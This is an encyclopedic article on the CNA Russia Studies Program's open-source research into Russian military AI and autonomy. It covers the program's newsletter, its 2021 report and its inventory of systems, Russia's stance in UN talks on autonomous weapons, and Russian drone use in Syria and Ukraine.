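# The CNA Russia Studies Program and its research on Russian military AI

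## The program, its newsletter and its early work on Russian military robots, to 2020

CNA is a non-profit research organization in Arlington, Virginia. It runs the Institute for Public Research and the Center for Naval Analyses, the US Navy Department's only federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is a privately run, non-profit research body that works for a US government sponsor under a long-term contract. Government offices commission and pay for its studies, but its analysts are not government employees.

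CNA's Russia Studies Program follows the Russian armed forces. Much of its published work is open-source research, which analyzes public material such as laws, official statements, military journals, company announcements and news. In 2020 it began regularly using this method to study Russian military artificial intelligence (AI) and the drones and robots that Russia hopes to equip with it.

The program's work on Russia is much older than its interest in AI. According to CNA's *Russia Studies Program*, a web page from about the start of 2021, the work goes back to studies of Soviet naval doctrine in the 1960s and later expanded to Russian strategy, operations and decision-making. The page lists uncrewed systems and AI last among eight specialities, after subjects such as nuclear strategy and deterrence. Although its research subjects have changed, CNA (2025) still presents its open-source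 research in Russian as a legacy of those Cold War studies.

### Sponsors, public release and staff

The Navy Department and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's office for military AI from 2018 to 2022, both sponsored the AI work. CNA listed both on the documentation form of an early issue of its newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (no. 5, 2020). *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) also describes its year of research as work on behalf of the JAIC. The aim of that research was to map the whole Russian AI field, civilian and military, which is probably why university courses and chatbots take up more of the newsletter than weapons do.

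Both publications carry Distribution Statement A, the Pentagon's marking for documents that anyone may read and share. No. 5 is dated 1 July 2020 and stamped for release on 10 July. The marking does not mean that the Pentagon vouches for the contents. CNA describes the 2021 report as its own best opinion at the time, which the sponsor may not share. It says the opinions in no. 5 are those of the authors, and not necessarily those of CNA or the Navy. The program also produces classified studies, workshops and wargames, so outsiders see only part of its output and cannot know whether a classified study of a Russian weapon reached a different view from a public one.

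The program's place inside CNA has shifted. Ken Gause, head of the Adversary Analytics Program, approved newsletter no. 5 in July 2020 and the long report in May 2021. By 8 October 2021, Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, was approving the newsletter as director of the Russia Studies Program. He still had that title in The Outlook's *A Conversation with Michael Kofman* (2023), an interview of 15 May 2023. He joined the Carnegie Endowment the same year, according to its *Michael Kofman*.

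David Knoll now oversees the program as head of a wider CNA unit, Countering Threats and Challenges. CNA's *David Knoll, Ph.D* gives no starting date, but it lists him at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, partly as director of a study of the war in Ukraine. He is very unlikely to have begun overseeing the program before 2024, which leaves a gap after Kofman's departure.

Four analysts matter most for the AI work. Jeffrey Edmonds, a senior research scientist, is the first-named author of the 2021 report. Anya Fink is named as the individual author of newsletter no. 5. Dmitry Gorenburg, who also co-wrote the report, is a native Russian speaker with a Harvard doctorate in political science. CNA's *Dmitry Gorenburg, Ph.D* lists Kremlin decision-making, relations with China and naval strategy as his recent subjects. Samuel Bendett, the most widely quoted of the four, studies Russian drones, robots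 and military AI directly. He also has native fluency in Russian, and has degrees in politics, English, and law and diplomacy. Neither man trained as an engineer, which matters when a Russian manufacturer says its product contains AI but gives no detail.

Bendett also publishes often outside CNA. CNA's *Samuel Bendett* lists him as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and as an honorary "mad scientist" of a US Army initiative on future warfare. Another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published his chapter on Russian uncrewed vehicles in Syria in April 2020 and has since hosted him at events and on a podcast. CSIS's *Samuel Bendett* describes him as a CNA adviser. His texts for CNAS and CSIS are not CNA products, though CNA lists several of them among its program's news. A newspaper that quotes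 "Samuel Bendett of CNA" may be quoting a remark that appears in no CNA document.

### The newsletter

The newsletter began in 2020 under the title *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*. In no. 5 the editors refer back to nos. 3 and 4, and at one issue every two weeks the first would have come out in early May. Issues later became less frequent. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) reached no. 20 on 16 February 2021, but no. 23 did not appear until 8 October. The team also finished its long report between those dates. By October the newsletter had become CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), and each issue opened with a list of highlights. Publication then sped up again, with 22 more issues in eleven months. The latest known issue is no. 45 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), dated 7 September 2022, and it contains no notice that the series was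 ending.

The newsletter sorts its news into fixed sections: government and law, military and security, companies and markets, and education. Later issues add a section on international collaboration. Issues end with a "spotlight" on a single subject, such as the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon research agency DARPA, in no. 5; naval mines in no. 12 (CNA, 2020); and the Koalitsiya-SV artillery system in no. 29 (CNA, 2022). Military items are a minority, with two of the fourteen in no. 5 and four of the nineteen in no. 23.

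The sources are Russian newspapers such as *Izvestiya* and *Kommersant*, the state news agency TASS, technology sites such as CNews, and press releases from ministries and companies. By 2022 the analysts were also using *Krasnaya Zvezda*, a newspaper of the Russian Ministry of Defense (MOD), and channels on the messaging service Telegram. Every item ends with its sources, usually with the Russian title, a translation and a link, so readers who know Russian can check the analysts' work.

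Item 5 of newsletter no. 5, for example, joins two stories from 17 June 2020 under a heading about AI in military manufacturing and automated control systems. In the first, the state conglomerate Rostec and the software company Zyfra are developing a system for the factory that builds engines for the Yak-130 jet trainer. The software uses data about an engine's parts and assembly in a mathematical model of the finished engine, a digital "twin", to predict whether the real engine would pass its tests, so the factory can run fewer tests. In the second, *Izvestiya* describes a plan for Ka-52M helicopters to control drones. The drones would send targeting data to a single command system, which would use elements of AI to propose which forces should handle each task.

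In a separate paragraph that follows, headed "CNA Commentary", the analysts explain that the AI would sift incoming intelligence for a human operator to decide on, and that such command systems were still in development and testing, with some trials since 2018. This paragraph is the most useful part of the item because the opening sentence gives a different impression. It says that Russian companies already use AI in manufacturing and as a decision-making tool in the national military command system. The text below it refers only to a "proposed" factory system and a "proposal" for the helicopters, so quoting the opening sentence alone would misrepresent two plans as systems already in use.

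By issue 23, the military items no longer carried separate commentary, and the analysts' judgments appeared among the reported facts. For example, when Russia's space agency budgeted 564,500 rubles (about $7,500) to study guard robots, the analysts remarked within the story that the small sum suggested an exploratory effort. The inference is sensible, but a less careful reader could mistake it for part of the TASS report.

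The range of military sources is also narrower than the length of the source lists suggests. Anton Lavrov of *Izvestiya* co-wrote both the helicopter article and the article behind an item in no. 23 about a new five-year course for officers who will command drone units. Edmonds and colleagues also cite him several times. CNA attributes the news of the course to a Ministry of Defense announcement but lists only the newspaper article as a source. If one well-connected reporter makes a mistake, CNA can repeat it in the newsletter and then in the report without checking it against a second source.

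### What counts as autonomous

For weapons, the program uses the definitions in the 2012 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if a human supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or target groups that a human has selected. Because the distinction depends on whether a human selects the target, a weapon that steers itself for hours can still be semi-autonomous. An unarmed reconnaissance drone falls outside both definitions.

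Russian usage is looser. Edmonds and colleagues found no clear official classification in Russia and doubted that there was any rigorous discussion of where semi-autonomy ends. The MOD's encyclopedia defines a "robotic system" as one that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, both autonomously and under an operator's control. The entry covers both tank destroyers and mine-clearing vehicles. When Russia announces an "autonomous" robot, analysts therefore learn little about whether it can pick its own targets.

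The looseness can carry over into English. In June 2020 Bendett gave a talk on Marker, a ground robot that the Advanced Research Foundation uses as a test bed. CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020) records him saying that Russia planned to make Marker a fully autonomous weapon. He then described a plan in which the operator would designate the target, and the robot would work out its own route and choose the best weapon. Under the directive, such a machine is semi-autonomous. Bendett also reported the official Russian position that a human would always remain part of the decision, even while the MOD planned fully autonomous weapons for later.

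### Drones and ground robots in Syria

Russia's intervention in Syria, which began in 2015, gave the program most of its early evidence on how these machines performed in war. Edmonds and colleagues report that by July 2018 Russian drones had flown more than 23,000 missions there and spent 140,000 hours in the air, or about six hours a flight. They cite an MOD announcement of 6 July 2018 that has the same figure for hours in its headline, and they offer no outside count. Even if the totals are accurate, they measure only how much Russia used its drones, not how many targets the drones found.

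Bendett described that use in more detail in his CNAS talk, saying that Russian forces had for the first time flown short-, medium- and long-range drones in one campaign, and that drones had for the first time flown more sorties than crewed aircraft. The drones scouted, designated targets, helped control airstrikes and corrected artillery fire. This made them a central part of what the MOD calls the reconnaissance-fire and reconnaissance-strike contours, which link sensors to artillery, aircraft and long-range weapons so that forces can strike targets soon after spotting them. The fleet grew from fewer than 200 drones in 2012 and 2013 to more than 2,000 by 2020. The army organized them into companies, with platoons divided by the drones' size and range.

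Bendett also thought that Syria had led the MOD to start telling defense companies what it needed. Before 2015 the companies had mostly set the agenda, often with projects they had started themselves. By 2020 the MOD wanted machines that could recognize targets independently, use weapons, work in groups and swarms, and keep functioning under fire and electronic jamming.

Russia lacked a true combat drone in Syria. Its intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) aircraft could find a target, but artillery or a crewed aircraft had to hit it. The MOD did not announce until April 2021 that troops there had used a wearable command system, Strelets-M, to direct Orion strike drones onto targets, and that was a test. The finding that Russia lacked a combat drone deserves more trust than most in this early work, because the Russian sources had good reason to advertise a working one if it existed.

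The record on ground robots is less clear. Russia sent the Uran-6, a mine-clearing vehicle, and the Uran-9, an armed one, to Syria. In June 2018 Bendett wrote about Russia's ground robots for the US Army's Mad Scientist Laboratory blog, in a post with "a candid evaluation" in its title. Edmonds and colleagues cite that post in their passage on Syria, but only to support the point that the country served as a test bed. They mention no faults there and report that both vehicles were entering service. Bendett was franker, though brief, in his talk at CNAS. He said that not all the tests of combat drones and ground robots had succeeded, without specifying which had failed, but he thought it essential to learn how battlefield stress affects such machines. He also noted the MOD's announcement that the Uran-9 would join the forces.

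Entry into service is weak evidence that a Russian robot works, because the MOD can adopt a vehicle after disappointing trials. CNA's account of the Uran-9 in Syria gives no indication that the vehicle had problems. Bendett's post, which is not a CNA publication, describes the faults.

Rostec announced that Russian forces had also tested two loitering munitions, the Kub and the Lancet, in Syria, and that the Russian military would have priority in buying them. These drones circle over an area and destroy themselves on the target they strike. Edmonds and colleagues attribute the announcement to Rostec and give no results, number of launches or hit rate. Because Rostec had weapons to sell, its announcement shows little more than that the two drones existed and that the company wanted buyers to think of them as tested in combat.

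### The lessons of Nagorno-Karabakh

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan went to war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh and won within weeks. Edmonds and colleagues attribute the victory to a combination of reconnaissance drones, strike drones, loitering munitions and ground troops. They stress how hard it is to defend against large numbers of small drones. Kofman, who wrote about the war during the fighting and again in December, warned that great and middle powers would be mistaken to ignore it.

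The war exposed the same gap in Russia's forces that Syria had, since Azerbaijan already had the kind of armed drones that Russia was still testing. According to Edmonds and colleagues, the MOD responded by calling for strike drones and loitering munitions that could get through air defenses, destroy ground formations and work in swarms. For this they cite an article by the Russian defense analyst Ruslan Pukhov, dated 22 October 2020, before the fighting had ended, rather than a ministry document. The MOD may well have held that view, since it fits the wish list Bendett had described in June, but the article is weak evidence of official policy.

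Russian sources had a larger gap on eastern Ukraine. Russian forces had also flown drones there, for reconnaissance, artillery spotting and electronic warfare, and international observers had recorded them. But the MOD, which spoke openly about Syria and discussed Nagorno-Karabakh at length, said little about its own operations in Ukraine, and Russian reporting on them was sparse. Nine months before the full-scale invasion, Edmonds and colleagues published an account of how recent wars had shaped Russian thinking. Because the program depends on Russian-language public sources, they could give eastern Ukraine only a few sentences.

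## The 2021 report on AI and autonomy in Russia

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* devotes about 200 pages to laws, budgets, universities, companies, military thought, weapons and diplomacy, and only a few to recent wars. Eight analysts wrote the report: Edmonds, Bendett, Fink, Gorenburg, Kofman, Mary Chesnut, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller. During their year of work for the JAIC, they used the newsletter as an ongoing survey to find out which organizations mattered and where they needed to do more research.

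Edmonds and colleagues based their chapter on government mainly on official documents, but relied more on Russian news reports for the military chapter. They warn that many people who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand it. CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence helped them judge the technical significance of some claims, but they state that the report is not a technical review. It is therefore a good guide to who pays for Russian AI and what Russian officers write about it, but a poor guide to whether a given machine works, even though its best-known number is about machines.

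### A sector led by state-owned companies

Putin ordered a national AI strategy in February 2019, and it took effect that October. Sber, a state-owned bank that was trying to become a technology company, wrote the draft. The strategy guides state programs to 2030 but sets no budget. It contains the first definition of AI in Russian law: a set of technologies that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and at least match human results on specific tasks.

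Sber also drafted two documents that covered funding. Its October 2019 roadmap estimated that 392 billion rubles would be needed through 2024, with only 57 billion coming from the state budget. The "AI federal project", which the government approved in August 2020, came to about 36 billion. That December the deputy prime minister in charge, Dmitry Chernyshenko, told Putin that the project would instead get 86.5 billion, including 55 billion from Sber and 24.6 billion from the federal budget. Officials were slow to spend the money they had. The parent program, "Digital Economy", used 53.6 percent of its budget in 2019 and 20.6 percent of the year's allocation in the first nine months of 2020.

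Edmonds and colleagues describe a field that state-owned companies lead and that depends heavily on federal money. The documents support the first point but only partly support the second, because in Chernyshenko's plan Sber would pay more than twice as much as the federal budget. The money comes from the state in a broad sense, but much of it passes through a bank with its own commercial interests, and Putin reminded its head, German Gref, that Sber was a bank first.

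Russia had large private technology companies, such as Yandex, but few startups compared with the United States or China. A Russian economist cited in the report warned that subsidies would teach companies to chase grants instead of becoming more efficient. In one Russian survey, 72 percent of large companies and 42 percent of small ones used state support, and 39 percent of startups found it disappointing. The field also depended on American, Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductor equipment. Few foreign companies apart from Samsung and Huawei had a strong presence in Russia. Huawei, a Chinese company, had opened ten joint laboratories with Russian institutions by 2020.

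The figures on staff are less certain. One official put the shortage of IT workers at between 500,000 and 1 million. Gref counted only 6,000 to 6,500 AI developers in Russia, while the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology counted 16,000 active AI researchers. According to the report, these numbers measure different things, and the last one probably includes people in neighboring fields. Pay explains much of the emigration, since Russian developers earned about a quarter as much as their American counterparts. The report's evidence on the arms industry was already five years old. In 2016, half of the industry's enterprises were short of staff, and only 4 percent of its specialists were under 30.

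According to the chapter on government, some ministries are likely to overstate their progress on AI to win more state funds. The MOD and the arms makers have the same incentive, and much of the military chapter relies on their announcements.

### What Russian officers want from AI

Russian military writers care most about handling information. Their goal is "information dominance," which means collecting and analyzing battlefield data faster than the enemy and disrupting the enemy's command so badly that it cannot keep up. Edmonds and colleagues trace this focus partly to the Soviet army, which had enormous firepower but struggled to see the battlefield, and to Russian forces' poor reconnaissance in the 2008 war with Georgia.

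The main tool is the automated control system, a network that links sensors, headquarters and weapons. In a 2019 drill of the Caspian flotilla, air, land and sea forces fed the targets they detected into one such system in real time, and commanders chose how to attack each target based on its type. According to press reports, the system had "AI elements". In June 2019, another network linked S-400 and Pantsir air defense systems, aircraft and the Black Sea Fleet to repel a simulated attack on Crimea by 70 cruise missiles. Human operators ran that network, but the MOD hoped that a later version would find targets and assign missiles to them by itself.

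The National Defense Management Center in Moscow, which the MOD opened in December 2014, is at the top of the network. Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu said in 2019 that the ministry had built a system to predict wars. It would store the details of past campaigns, such as the number of ships and aircraft around Yugoslavia before NATO's attack, and raise an alarm when a similar pattern appeared elsewhere. A database with an alarm could do what he described without AI. The CNA team compared the system with a DARPA research program aimed at recognizing complex events from learned templates. They found no sign that the Russian center had anything similar, and little information on how its system would learn from mistakes.

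Air defense gives Russia a more concrete reason to want AI. Russian officers have watched the United States repeatedly open wars with salvos of long-range precision weapons, and they doubt that people can sort dozens of missiles with different speeds, altitudes and courses in the time available. According to Russian reports, the Pantsir system locates targets, ranks them by danger and recommends how to shoot them down.

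*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* links the military's interest in AI for its nuclear forces to fear of a US first strike. If a US attack with precision weapons and cyber operations destroyed much of Russia's nuclear arsenal, US missile defenses might stop enough of the remaining warheads to keep damage to the United States below an unacceptable level. Washington would then have a reason to strike first. Russia's apparent answer is to launch its missiles on warning, before the attack can destroy them. The military plans to put AI into its early-warning radars to save time in assessing warnings. According to a TASS article cited in the report, no part of the upgraded system will "think" for itself.

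Perimeter, a Soviet-designed system nicknamed the "Dead Hand", already automates part of Russia's nuclear command. Commanders switch it on in a crisis. Its sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack, and it can order retaliation if the country's leaders are out of action. The authors believe that Perimeter is only semi-automatic, with a human crew that checks the sensor reports before using its delegated authority. They infer that Russia prefers to keep people in the nuclear chain of command. An article in *Voennaya Mysl*, the journal of the General Staff, supports this inference. Its military authors write that AI should analyze the situation and people should decide.

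### The dispute over human control

The Russian debate was less settled for conventional weapons. In December 2020 Putin said that AI would never replace people and that weapons using it should be "faithful assistants" under ultimate human control. Yuri Borisov, then deputy defense minister, had argued in 2018 that technologies made by humans would not work without humans. But Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, argued in *Voennaya Mysl* in January 2021 that the move from human control of military robots to greater autonomy was inevitable and that Russia had to plan for it.

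Edmonds and colleagues found no attempt to reconcile these positions and could not tell where human control would end and independent action begin. They also saw signs that the MOD was already planning robots that could act without people. They attributed the sense of inevitability to Russian beliefs that the United States and China intended to build such weapons and that Russia therefore had to build them too.

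The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Zarudnitsky wrote of moving from controlling a robot to setting it tasks. Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, predicted in 2020 that robots would gradually replace soldiers, but that a person would set the task and keep control. An officer who gives a robot a task is arguably in control in Putin's sense too. But these statements leave open who picks the target, so a robot ordered to clear a street could be either autonomous or semi-autonomous.

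### How many AI systems?

In June 2021, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the JAIC's director, wrote in an email to the magazine *National Defense* that the CNA report had identified more than 150 AI-enabled military systems at various stages of development. Tadjdeh (2021) published the figure in *Algorithmic Warfare*, under a headline about Russia's expanding fleet of AI-enabled weapons.

The inventory behind the figure supports a much weaker claim. Edmonds and colleagues write that they "cast a wide net" and included systems whose use of AI was unclear, because many Russian reports described a product only as having "AI components". The 41 entries in a short table in the main text include quantum computing at the state nuclear company Rosatom and the engine-factory software from Rostec and Zyfra, which the newsletter had described as a proposal a year earlier. A single mention of AI or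 autonomous activity was enough for inclusion in the full list in Appendix D.

That list fills 25 pages. The first ten, which cover aircraft and sea vehicles, hold 67 entries, so at the same density the whole would run to about 165, and Groen's total is plausible as a count of rows. The development status of those 67 entries is as follows:

| Status in Appendix D | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Basic research, including projects moving to a prototype | 5 |
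| Prototype in development | 32 |
| Fielded prototype | 18 |
| In production | 12 |

Fewer than one in five of the 67 systems had reached production. The "AI/Autonomy Aspect" column contains the word "AI" or "autonomy" for only nine of them. For most of the others, it gives only the system's job, such as "Tactical ISR". The only aircraft labeled "AI-enabled", a vertical-takeoff drone from the manufacturer Zala, is also the only entry without a link to a source. Other rows cover a reconnaissance drone disguised as an owl, a drone for rescuing people from burning buildings, another for oil and gas companies, and a family of combat drones that MiG had never shown in public.

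The authors did this deliberately, to capture the breadth of the field, and they explained why. In their profile of the Altius, a long-range drone, they note that human operators still controlled Russian military drones at every stage of flight. But "AI-enabled" is the wrong label for the inventory, because it counts projects that somebody had linked to AI or autonomy. It does not show how many Russian weapons used AI in 2021.

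The report's main text and appendix differ in how they describe Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead for use against coasts. The main text calls it autonomous, or at least semi-autonomous, but says that the Russian government has not disclosed its level of AI or autonomy and that it is unclear whether it uses machine learning. It cites a Russian article suggesting that complex algorithms might help Poseidon follow the sea floor, but says that robots have long been able to plan a path and that crossing an ocean is fairly simple unless the vehicle stays very close to the bottom. The appendix omits these doubts and lists "Autonomy and AI for navigation". Poseidon's status also differs, from "in development" in one table to "fielded prototype" in the other.

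According to the head of the institute that makes the POM-3 landmine, it can tell a soldier from a civilian such as a farmer. A seismic sensor in the ground picks up footsteps, and an algorithm compares them with the patterns of people walking with and without military gear. If it detects a soldier within range, the mine throws a warhead 1 to 1.5 meters into the air, where it explodes. The report cites two Russian news articles and no test results. It notes that sea mines have long recognized ships by their signatures, so the AI may not be new, and it raises the question of what assumptions the classification relies on. A farmer carrying a heavy load, for example, could be mistaken for a soldier. The summary table still lists the POM-3 as having "autonomous target identification and activation".

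### Russia's position at the United Nations

Participants in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, disagree about whether such weapons exist. Russia took part in person from 2014. In September 2020 it tried to get a meeting postponed and then stayed away.

Edmonds and colleagues report three Russian objections to new rules on autonomous weapons. The first is that states have not agreed on what these weapons are, so a ban might also cover useful civilian technology. The second is that humanitarian law already applies to them, and Russian law can deal with any weapon that would violate it. The third is that the weapons do not exist yet, so talks about restricting them are premature. Russia did present "meaningful human control" as a possible point of agreement, but doubted that states could define "meaningful" without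 politicizing the definition.

The authors criticize this position. They cite critics who call it hypocritical, saying that Russian companies are among the most active in developing autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that the United States also opposed binding rules, but in their view only Russia was unwilling to cooperate even on a definition. They expected Russia to keep resisting limits as long as autonomous systems remained a budget priority.

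Their own findings, though, partly support the Russian diplomats. Elsewhere in the report they judge that Russia did not appear able to produce the fully autonomous vehicles that the Advanced Research Foundation had in mind. However, if the POM-3 mine works as its maker describes, it chooses which people to kill with no human involved, and the claim that such weapons do not exist is hard to maintain. The evidence from other countries was also disputed. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, cites a March 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munition had been set to attack without an operator in Libya, but whether it did so remains unclear.

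Russian leaders have also called for limits. In 2019 Nikolai Patrushev, secretary of the Security Council, compared the potential damage from AI and other new technologies to that of weapons of mass destruction. In September 2020 Putin asked the UN General Assembly for common rules on digital technology. Bendett examined the contrast in "Putin Urges AI Limits — But for Thee, Not Me?", a 2020 essay for the website Defense One. The suspicion in that title fits the speech, since Putin worried about extremists obtaining the technology and about threats to traditions and morality, and rules against either would not restrict Russia's own weapons.

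By July 2022 Russia was also arguing that autonomous weapons had advantages. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, quotes its UN mission as saying that such weapons could make fewer errors than people, because they feel no fear, panic or desire for revenge, and that greater accuracy could spare civilians. Russia still called the loss of meaningful human control inadmissible and opposed a binding treaty. Zysk finds the argument about civilians shallow given Russia's attacks on them in Ukraine, and notes that the AI ethics code Russia adopted in 2021 covers only civilian uses.

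### How others used the report

CNA presented the report by Edmonds and colleagues as the first major US research on Russia's AI and autonomy efforts. That description is fair given the report's breadth, though it drew on earlier American studies of Russia's state-owned companies and AI publications. A Pentagon information center reposted CNA's summary within the month.

Nadibaidze, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, and Zysk, writing for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, both cite a separate paper that CNA's Fink published in November 2021. They cite it for the distinction in Russian military writing between "automation", which covers remotely controlled and pre-programmed systems, and "intellectualization", which means adding machine learning and similar techniques. Both conclude that Russia was considerably better at automation. Zysk's examples of automation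 include Soviet designs such as Perimeter and the Granit anti-ship missile.

This is a useful correction to the CNA inventory, which covers both AI and autonomy in a single column, so a reader often cannot tell whether a machine learns from data or follows a script. The three studies largely agree on the broader picture. Zysk, like the CNA team, blames a state-driven system for much of Russia's difficulty, but also thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the country's ambitions. This agreement adds less confidence than it would if the studies were independent, because Nadibaidze used the same kinds of public material as CNA, and Zysk cites both Nadibaidze and Fink. If Russian officials and manufacturers exaggerated what their systems could do, that could have skewed all three studies.

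## Invasion and sanctions, 2022 to 2023

On 2 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, CNA released a forecast by Edmonds and Bendett (2022), *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict*. They expected drones to play a large part in an invasion and ground and sea robots a small one, and they listed 18 systems that Russia might use. Thirteen months later, in *Russia's Use of Uncrewed Systems in Ukraine*, Edmonds and Bendett (2023) reported evidence of all 11 drones on that list and two of its four ground robots, but none of its three sea systems.

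The list missed two kinds of drone that later became very important, Chinese commercial quadcopters and Iranian Shaheds. The forecast did mention, based on an *Izvestiya* article co-written by Anton Lavrov, that the MOD had confirmed mass purchases of quadcopters in January 2021. There was little sign of them when the war began. The analysts were franker about ground robots than the 2021 report had been, and described the Uran-9's failures in Syria, which affected its movement, communications, firing and its operator's view of the surroundings.

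### Two essays from the first weeks

Bendett wrote *Where Are Russia's Drones?* (2022) for Defense One about five days into the invasion. He cited many social media posts showing small Russian columns driving into ambushes without support. Reconnaissance drones are supposed to prevent such losses, and Russian forces had practiced with them for a decade. Ukraine's air defenses and jammers may have been keeping the drones away, or observers may have been missing them, since most Russian drones are too small to see at their usual height of a mile or more. The president of Belarus had said that reconnaissance drones flew over Ukraine in the first hours of the invasion, and Ukraine's military reported using anti-drone systems near Mariupol on the first day.

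Both explanations were partly right. *Russia's War in Ukraine* (Lawrence, 2022) cites a count by the open-source site Oryx of 18 Russian drones lost by the end of March, so Russia was certainly flying drones. But Edmonds and Bendett later concluded that Russia had used them little at first, probably because its leaders expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Kofman had told The New York Times (2022) much the same, calling the invasion "a bungled regime-change operation".

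The second essay, Defense One's *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (2022), which CNAS dates to 15 April, covered AI. There was now much less Russian talk of military AI than in 2021. Bendett found no overt evidence of AI in Russian command or intelligence work, apart from one deepfake meant to discredit the Ukrainian government. The drones and the one mine-clearing robot on display were all remote-controlled.

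He argued that the war could hobble Russian AI research for years, because foreign technology companies were pulling out, IT workers were leaving, and sanctions were cutting off chips and joint research. He was more cautious about weapons, since much military AI work was secret and had little private involvement, which he thought made the effect of sanctions hard to estimate. The essay's title is gloomier than its text, in which he expected research to continue. Two weeks later he joined an event at the Institute for Security and Technology, *Russia's AI Disconnect* (2022), whose subtitle included the words "looming collapse".

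### Drones on the battlefield

In September 2022 Edmonds and colleagues looked back on their own report in *A Year's Reflection*, a paper of about five pages that CNA published under the program's name alone. They did not intend it as a sourced document, and it has almost no references. Most of the evidence for its battlefield findings is in Bendett and Edmonds's *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine* (July 2022) and the longer study of March 2023.

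The team found that reconnaissance drones had guided Russian fire with some effect, but Ukrainian defenses had destroyed many of them, leaving gaps in what Russian units could see. Bendett thought Russia had probably lost dozens of Orlan-10s, the most common model, in the early days of the invasion (Tucker, 2022, *Russia Seems to Be Running Low on Drones*).

The program's publications differ on how quickly Russian artillery struck targets found by drones. On 7 September CNA's newsletter relayed a claim in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the MOD's newspaper, that only minutes passed between a drone spotting a target and the strike. Six months later Edmonds and Bendett judged the response slow, which made moving targets hard to hit. They cite a Russian Telegram channel that blamed the delay on Russian units using their drones at battalion level or below, while Ukrainian units sent live pictures to higher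 headquarters. The later judgment is more believable, because the newspaper had good reason to praise the gunners.

Russia lacked long-range strike drones, as it had in Syria. Edmonds and Bendett estimated that it began the war with no more than several dozen Orions and Forpost-Rs. After some early attacks, both types seemed to fly only reconnaissance, partly because Russia feared losing more of them.

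Small drones were also in short supply, and some soldiers called themselves "blind kittens" because they could not see even a few kilometers ahead. Volunteers raised money on Telegram for Mavics, civilian quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI, and looked for them abroad after DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. Soldiers used them to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop small bombs. Some Telegram commentators said that a third of the quadcopters sent to the front were lost on their first or second mission because operators lacked skill. In September 2022, about 300 operators and enthusiasts met in Nizhny Novgorod to train instructors. The organizers also discussed an archive of drone video that could one day be used to train AI.

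Telegram gave the analysts a way to check manufacturers' claims, which the 2021 report had mostly lacked. In August 2022 the arms maker Almaz-Antey announced a light drone with 90 percent Russian components, and the newsletter could only note that the company had not described the other 10 percent. When Almaz-Antey presented its Dobrynya quadcopter a few months later, bloggers recognized the frame of a Chinese racing drone. Within about two days the company conceded that the camera, transmitters, speed controller and antennas were imports. Bendett told Breaking Defense (2023) that such openness was unprecedented. The bloggers had their own biases, though, and Edmonds and Bendett looked for independent confirmation and checked where videos had been filmed.

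The Lancet's record improved during the war. In July 2022 Bendett and Edmonds had seen only a limited number of strikes by Lancets and Kubs, and several Kubs appeared to have crashed without exploding. By March 2023 they were citing reports that the Lancet played a key role against Ukrainian artillery. They also gave two weakly sourced figures. An unnamed source quoted by a state news agency said several hundred Kubs and Lancets had been used by October 2022, and a Telegram channel reported an order for 1,500 Lancets for the front.

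Iran supplied drones that Russian factories could not, and the first reached Russia in August 2022. The most important was the Shahed-136 (called the Geran-2 in Russia), a loitering munition that reportedly costs about $20,000 and has a range of hundreds of kilometers. Ukraine shot down up to three-quarters of the first batch, according to various sources, but Russia still used Shaheds to cripple supplies of electricity, heat and water.

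Edmonds and Bendett also reported plans for a factory in Yelabuga, Russia, that could build at least 6,000 Iranian-designed drones. They gave the same number as the most Iran had agreed to supply. Both figures come from newspaper accounts of intelligence, so they may derive from a single estimate. But the analysts were right to warn that Russia might mass-produce the drones, and CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* now says Russia has mastered the design more thoroughly than Iran.

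### No sign of AI

*A Year's Reflection* reports that the team had not identified any use of AI or machine learning in Russian military activity in Ukraine. The analysts add that such use is harder to identify because AI lacks the "usual visual indicators".

A video of a Lancet drone hitting a howitzer looks the same whether a person steered the drone all the way or software took over in the last seconds. To tell the difference, an analyst needs the drone's processor and code, or a frank account from an operator or engineer. Much of the public evidence on Russian drones came from wrecks, as the Center for Public Integrity's *How drones in Ukraine help fuel propaganda and shape perception* points out, but software that sorts intelligence at a headquarters leaves no wreckage to examine. The Russian media, which had supplied most of the program's leads on AI, were now reporting little on the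 subject.

The Lancet's makers had advertised it as "highly autonomous" in identifying and destroying targets, but a Russian military commentator wrote in October 2022 that a second drone finds the target and that operators bring the Lancet into position by hand. This account casts doubt on the advertising, though it does not rule out software for the final approach. The team's finding supports, at most, the conclusion that by September 2022 AI had not changed Russian operations in a way that outsiders could see.

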